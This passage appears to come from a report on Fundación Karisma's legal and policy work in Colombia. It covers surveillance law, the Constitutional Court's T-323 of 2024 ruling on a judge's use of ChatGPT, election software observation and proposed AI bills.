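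The reasoning on article 17 is somewhat circular. The claimants complained that the law wrongly distinguishes monitoring from interception, and the Court replied that the law distinguishes them. The claimants also had difficulty being more precise about what the agencies do. In December 2024 the army and the police gave the reporting judge their technical manuals in sealed envelopes. He kept the manuals secret and returned them in May 2025, because he did not think the Court needed them to review the text of a law. The Court did not decide whether the two articles are constitutional in light of the CAJAR judgment, so someone else can bring a better-prepared challenge.

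### Deleted information about surveillance technology

Outsiders can sometimes learn from vendors what surveillance technology the state has bought. Karisma filed a tutela against a company that had deleted published information about such technology sold to the state, and lost at first instance and on appeal.

The case shows that information from suppliers can disappear, since a supplier may publish details of a sale to attract customers and remove them after criticism. A researcher who has not saved a copy then has to ask the public body that bought the technology. The state has stronger duties of transparency than a private company, as the Court's ruling on the Cali internet cuts shows, but an intelligence agency can refuse the request under article 33.

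## Artificial intelligence and software used by the state

On 30 January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena used ChatGPT while writing a tutela ruling about an autistic boy's medical costs. The case, T-9.301.656, led the Constitutional Court to set rules for judges' use of AI for the first time.

### A judge consults ChatGPT

The boy's mother, whom the Court calls Blanca to protect his identity, is single and lives in extreme poverty. She wanted his health insurer to waive the fees for his therapies, pay for transport and guarantee comprehensive treatment. The insurer replied that autism is not in itself a mental disability, so the exemption from fees did not apply. In December 2022 a municipal judge ordered the insurer to drop the fees and cover transport to the therapies, but refused to order comprehensive treatment because no doctor had prescribed it. The insurer appealed.

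The Cartagena judge upheld the ruling. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) reconstructs how he did so. He first stated his position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to health care. He then announced that he would use ChatGPT 3.5 to "extend the arguments" of his decision, citing a 2022 law on technology in court proceedings. He asked it four things:

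- whether a minor with autism is exempt from therapy fees;
- whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases;
- whether the fee is a barrier to health care;
- whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

The judge copied his questions and ChatGPT's answers into his ruling. The answers cited Law 1753 of 2015 as the basis for the boy's exemption, whereas the Constitutional Court later relied on two other laws, from 2011 and 2013, and a 2022 decree. A judge can easily miss this kind of mistake when the conclusion is correct.

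A selection chamber did not choose the case for review in April 2023, but two of the Court's judges and the ombudsman's office asked the Court to reconsider because the AI question was new. Another chamber selected it in June.

### Karisma's submissions

Fundación Karisma intervened as part of the Digital Rights Index network, and the Court also invited it to answer questions and send a second submission. Castañeda, de Brigard and colleagues (2023) answered the questions on behalf of Karisma and El Veinte on 8 September 2023.

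They asked the Court to uphold the Cartagena ruling because earlier cases had already settled that people with autism do not pay these fees and because they considered the judge's reasoning sufficient. They also thought this was a poor case from which to draw general rules. The law was clear and nobody had suffered harm, so a court generalising from these facts would probably underestimate the risks.

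Most of those risks come from how a language model works. It calculates a likely sequence of words in response to the user's text, and its developers train it to produce plausible writing, which may be false, so it can invent a precedent. A search engine's user sees the sources and decides which to trust, but ChatGPT gave the judge a finished answer without sources. Castañeda and colleagues added that ChatGPT might favour American or European case law because its training data contained more of it. They also feared that a system trained on past decisions would hold back changes in the law, and that judges would trust a machine's answer too readily. They objected in particular to the question about granting tutelas, in which the judge asked the tool for the outcome of the case.

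Some of the evidence Karisma and El Veinte presented concerned software quite different from ChatGPT. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to predict reoffending. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to overestimate someone's risk than to underestimate it. Another British system treated debts as assets and affected 2,200 maintenance cases between former spouses. These examples show that a design choice or a fault can harm people without a judge noticing, but they don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes. The two organizations acknowledged that risk-scoring tools differ from a general chatbot.

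They nevertheless opposed a ban, because nobody can reliably detect AI-written text once it has been lightly paraphrased, and because a ban would encourage judges to hide their use of AI. They pointed to a Peruvian judge who had used ChatGPT for a child-support calculation and a Mexican electoral magistrate who had asked it about a campaign slogan. Both cases came to light only because the judges disclosed them. Even then, the Peruvian judge supplied a link that did not lead to his query, and the Mexican magistrate did not specify what he had asked.

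Karisma and El Veinte also doubted that the tool would save much time, because checking an answer can take as long as writing the argument. They asked the Court to order the body that administers the judiciary, or whichever authority was competent, to draw up a public policy with these safeguards: suitable tools, transparency, education, data protection and human responsibility.

### Judgment T-323 of 2024

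On 2 August 2024, a three-judge chamber ruled that the Cartagena judge had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. Due process entitles people to a decision by a competent, impartial human judge who gives proper reasons.

The chamber inferred from the order of the judge's written reasoning that he had consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision, and he told the Court the same thing. This evidence is not conclusive, because a judge can consult a chatbot first and put its answers at the end. A firmer reason for upholding the ruling is that its argument holds without ChatGPT's answers.

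The Corte Constitucional did find fault with the judge's conduct. He had disclosed the tool and copied out its answers, but this only partly met his duty of transparency, and he had included imprecise information in the ruling. But he had protected the family's privacy by not entering any personal data.

In March 2024 the reporting judge's staff put the Cartagena judge's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 again. One was whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, and the original answer was yes. When the staff repeated that question word for word, the response was that ChatGPT had no real-time access to case-law databases. After they added that they were asking as a Colombian labour judge, the answer was yes again. The test was small and newer models have replaced ChatGPT 3.5, but the results show why a judge who relies on an answer should record the date, the full question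 and any context supplied.

The Court set four conditions for judges who use AI:

- **No substitution of human reasoning.** A judge may use AI for administration, for support such as finding case law, and for correcting or summarising text. The judge alone must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, reason and decide.
- **Transparency.** The judge must disclose how they used the tool and where its results appear in the decision.
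- **Responsibility.** The judge must have training, understand the risks, justify the use of the tool and verify its answers.
- **Privacy.** The judge must protect personal and sensitive data.

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the judiciary's governing council, explains these duties in more detail in *ABC Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), its guide to the judgment for courts. Judges who use AI must tell the parties, describe the system's abilities and limits, and explain why they needed it. They may ask a general tool such as ChatGPT descriptive questions, but not how to resolve a case. The Cartagena judge's question about granting tutelas would break that rule.

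The Court gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura four months from notification of the judgment to publish guidance on generative AI, especially ChatGPT. It also told the council to circulate the judgment to every court and continue training through the judicial school. The council told judges and staff to apply the Court's criteria directly until the judiciary had its own guidelines.

The Court only urged judges to assess whether they were using AI properly, although it also said that judicial staff "will apply" twelve principles, including human control and risk prevention. In the Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Relatoría Análisis de la sentencia T-323* (2025), a speaker praised the softer wording as a good example of respect for judicial autonomy.

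### Comparing the judgment with Karisma's requests

| Karisma and El Veinte's position | The Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Uphold the ruling in the boy's favour | Upheld it in part and strengthened it: the insurer must cover transport to all treatment for his autism and make sure clinics apply the fee exemption |
| Do not base general rules on this case | Set general rules, but called them an initial approach that would need review as technology and law changed |
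| Do not ban generative AI | Allowed it as an aid, but not as a substitute for the judge |
| Order a public policy on safeguards | Ordered a guide, manual or guidelines within four months |
| Use tools suited to the task | Made suitability a principle and encouraged the judiciary to build its own platform |
| Explain how a tool works, when judges use it and its place in the decision | Required all three |
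| Educate judges and the public | Ordered more training in the judiciary, but no public education |
| Protect personal data, especially from reuse by private companies | Barred judges from entering non-public case data into privately owned AI |
| Hold judges responsible and repair harm to court users | Held judges responsible, but ordered no scheme for reparation |
| Have the Justice Ministry promote the policy in conciliation and arbitration centres | Made no such order |

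The judgment contains unusually direct evidence of Karisma's influence. The Corte Constitucional quotes Karisma and El Veinte on AI's bias towards the global north and its dependence on past data. It also repeats their wording without attribution in several other passages, including those on bias in ChatGPT, judges' undisclosed use of AI, black-box algorithms and the reuse of personal data. However, more than twenty people and institutions took part, and some of the same ideas appear in the international standards that Karisma cited. The borrowed passages show that the Court used the submission, but it might have ruled the same way without it.

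The Court was stricter than Karisma on privacy. Karisma had asked for safeguards when judges handle sensitive data, but the Court prohibited entering semi-private, private or confidential case data into a privately owned system. A judge may therefore ask ChatGPT a general question about health fees but may not upload a child's medical file for a summary.

The main disagreement was over whether to make general rules from this case. The Court had good reason to act because judges were already using these tools without any specific rules. But some of the resulting duties are almost impossible to meet. According to the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, a judge must make sure that the system's training data is recent, sufficient and relevant to Colombia, yet the Court observed that it was unclear how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. A careful judge might therefore avoid the tool, while a less careful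 one would have a reason not to disclose using it. Karisma had warned that a ban would have this effect.

The Supreme Court's civil chamber has since dealt with a more harmful use of AI. In order AC739-2026, it sanctioned a lawyer for submitting non-existent legal information generated by AI without checking it, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT*. The case concerned a lawyer's filing, so it does not show how courts will enforce the duties that T-323 places on judges.

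### Observing election software

Karisma also went to court over its own access to state software. It was a technical observer at the 2023 regional elections, which the national registry, the Registraduría, organised with technology from contractors. The registry and one contractor, UT Disproel, imposed confidentiality terms that made access difficult for Karisma. Karisma had had similar problems in 2022.

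Fundación Karisma filed a tutela claiming a right to observe without signing disproportionate commitments to the registry's suppliers. The word "disproportionate" allows for some secrecy. A supplier can reasonably ask observers not to reveal a security flaw that someone could exploit before polling day. A term that prevents them from reporting a fault after the election is much harder to justify, because the public then has to trust a check whose results it cannot see.

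Karisma's annual report for 2023, published in September 2024, described the case as awaiting selection by the Constitutional Court. The report did not give the lower courts' decisions, and the stage of the case does not show who won. If the Court did not select the case, the last lower-court ruling stands.

Two of the Court's judgments would help Karisma's argument. In the Cali case, the Court required the government to give the public truthful technical information. In T-323, it wrote that civil society must be able to understand where the state uses technology in "any public process", what results the technology has produced and how people can challenge it. Read literally, that passage covers elections, but it is part of the reasoning in a case about judges, so a lower court could decline to apply it to a registry's contracts.

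### Karisma and the AI bills

Karisma was working on AI regulation before the ChatGPT case. *Inteligencia Artificial, retos de la regulación* (Botero, 2022), a presentation given about ten weeks before the Cartagena ruling, discussed technologies including prediction algorithms, recommendation systems and computer vision.

On 1 December 2023, Karisma opposed Statutory Bill 200 of 2023, on AI, before the First Committee of the House of Representatives. Fundación Karisma (2023) supported regulation but argued that one law could not cover everything people call AI. The bill's definition was so broad that it included a pocket calculator. Karisma said a better definition would not solve the problem, because the term "AI" groups together systems with little in common, such as facial recognition, delivery-route software and chatbots. It wanted Congress to regulate particular uses, with different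 rules for the state and private companies.

The bill borrowed its risk categories from foreign laws. Risk-based regulation, the approach of the European Union's AI law, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and puts the strictest duties on the most dangerous. Karisma called this a good starting point but said Colombia faced other problems, which a law that copied foreign categories could miss. Colombia mostly buys AI from abroad, including the police's facial recognition system, which Karisma said was likely to make more mistakes with women and racialised people. Colombian workers also label data and moderate content for foreign companies, often in poor conditions.

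Karisma proposed a forum of all the interested groups to draft more specific rules. Its priorities included:

- automated decisions by public bodies, such as the system behind Sisbén, which classifies households for social programmes;
- automated surveillance, facial recognition and crime prediction;
- copyright rules that prevent researchers from using text and data mining;
- automated systems that affect people's working conditions.

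Karisma also wanted data protection law enforced against the state. The inspector general's office is responsible for supervising how public bodies handle personal data, but Karisma said the office had never used that power.

The case for a general risk-based law is that it can cover a new use before Congress has studied it, spares harmless uses from heavy duties, and gives companies and public bodies a single set of rules. Karisma's approach would produce more precise rules, but it requires Congress to pass several laws when it has struggled to pass one. Until those laws passed, people affected by an unregulated system would have to rely on general laws and the courts.

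The two approaches also overlap. In the ChatGPT case, Castañeda and colleagues had drawn on the European proposal and described the administration of justice as a high-risk area. They contrasted it with asking ChatGPT to organise a daily routine, which has little or no effect on anyone's rights. Karisma therefore accepted that duties should increase with risk, but it objected to importing the European categories and using them in place of an analysis of who might be harmed in Colombia.

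There is little sign that court rulings shaped this position. Fundación Karisma cited no judgments in its statement to Congress. The 2022 camera ruling, in which the Court discussed facial recognition, would have been useful, and the Cali ruling was also available. T-323 came eight months too late to influence the statement. Karisma was taking its existing views to both Congress and the Court. Several arguments in the statement had already appeared in the ChatGPT submission, including the danger of foreign training data and the need for public participation. The copyright argument goes back further, to Karisma's defence of exceptions for teachers in the case against Law 1520.

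Karisma had also told Congress that an AI law should settle difficult questions so that they did not end up in the courts. Bill 200 did not become law, and the Court soon had to answer one of those questions. In its guide to T-323, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura confirmed that Colombia still had no binding law specifically on AI. It listed the existing data protection laws, a 2019 national policy, a non-binding ethical framework from 2021 and an August 2024 circular from the data protection authority.

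Congress tried again with statutory bill 154 of 2024, and the Gaceta del Congreso (2024) published a notice of a public hearing on it. Because the bill was statutory, it had to pass by 20 June 2025 or start again. Congress also set up a temporary joint commission on AI regulation. *Relatoría séptima mesa multiactor* (Universidad de los Andes y Universidad Externado de Colombia) describes a meeting about the commission on 4 December 2024, with participants from government, business, universities and civil society. The range of participants resembled that of the forum Karisma had proposed, but the universities organised the meeting, and it had no power to draft a law.
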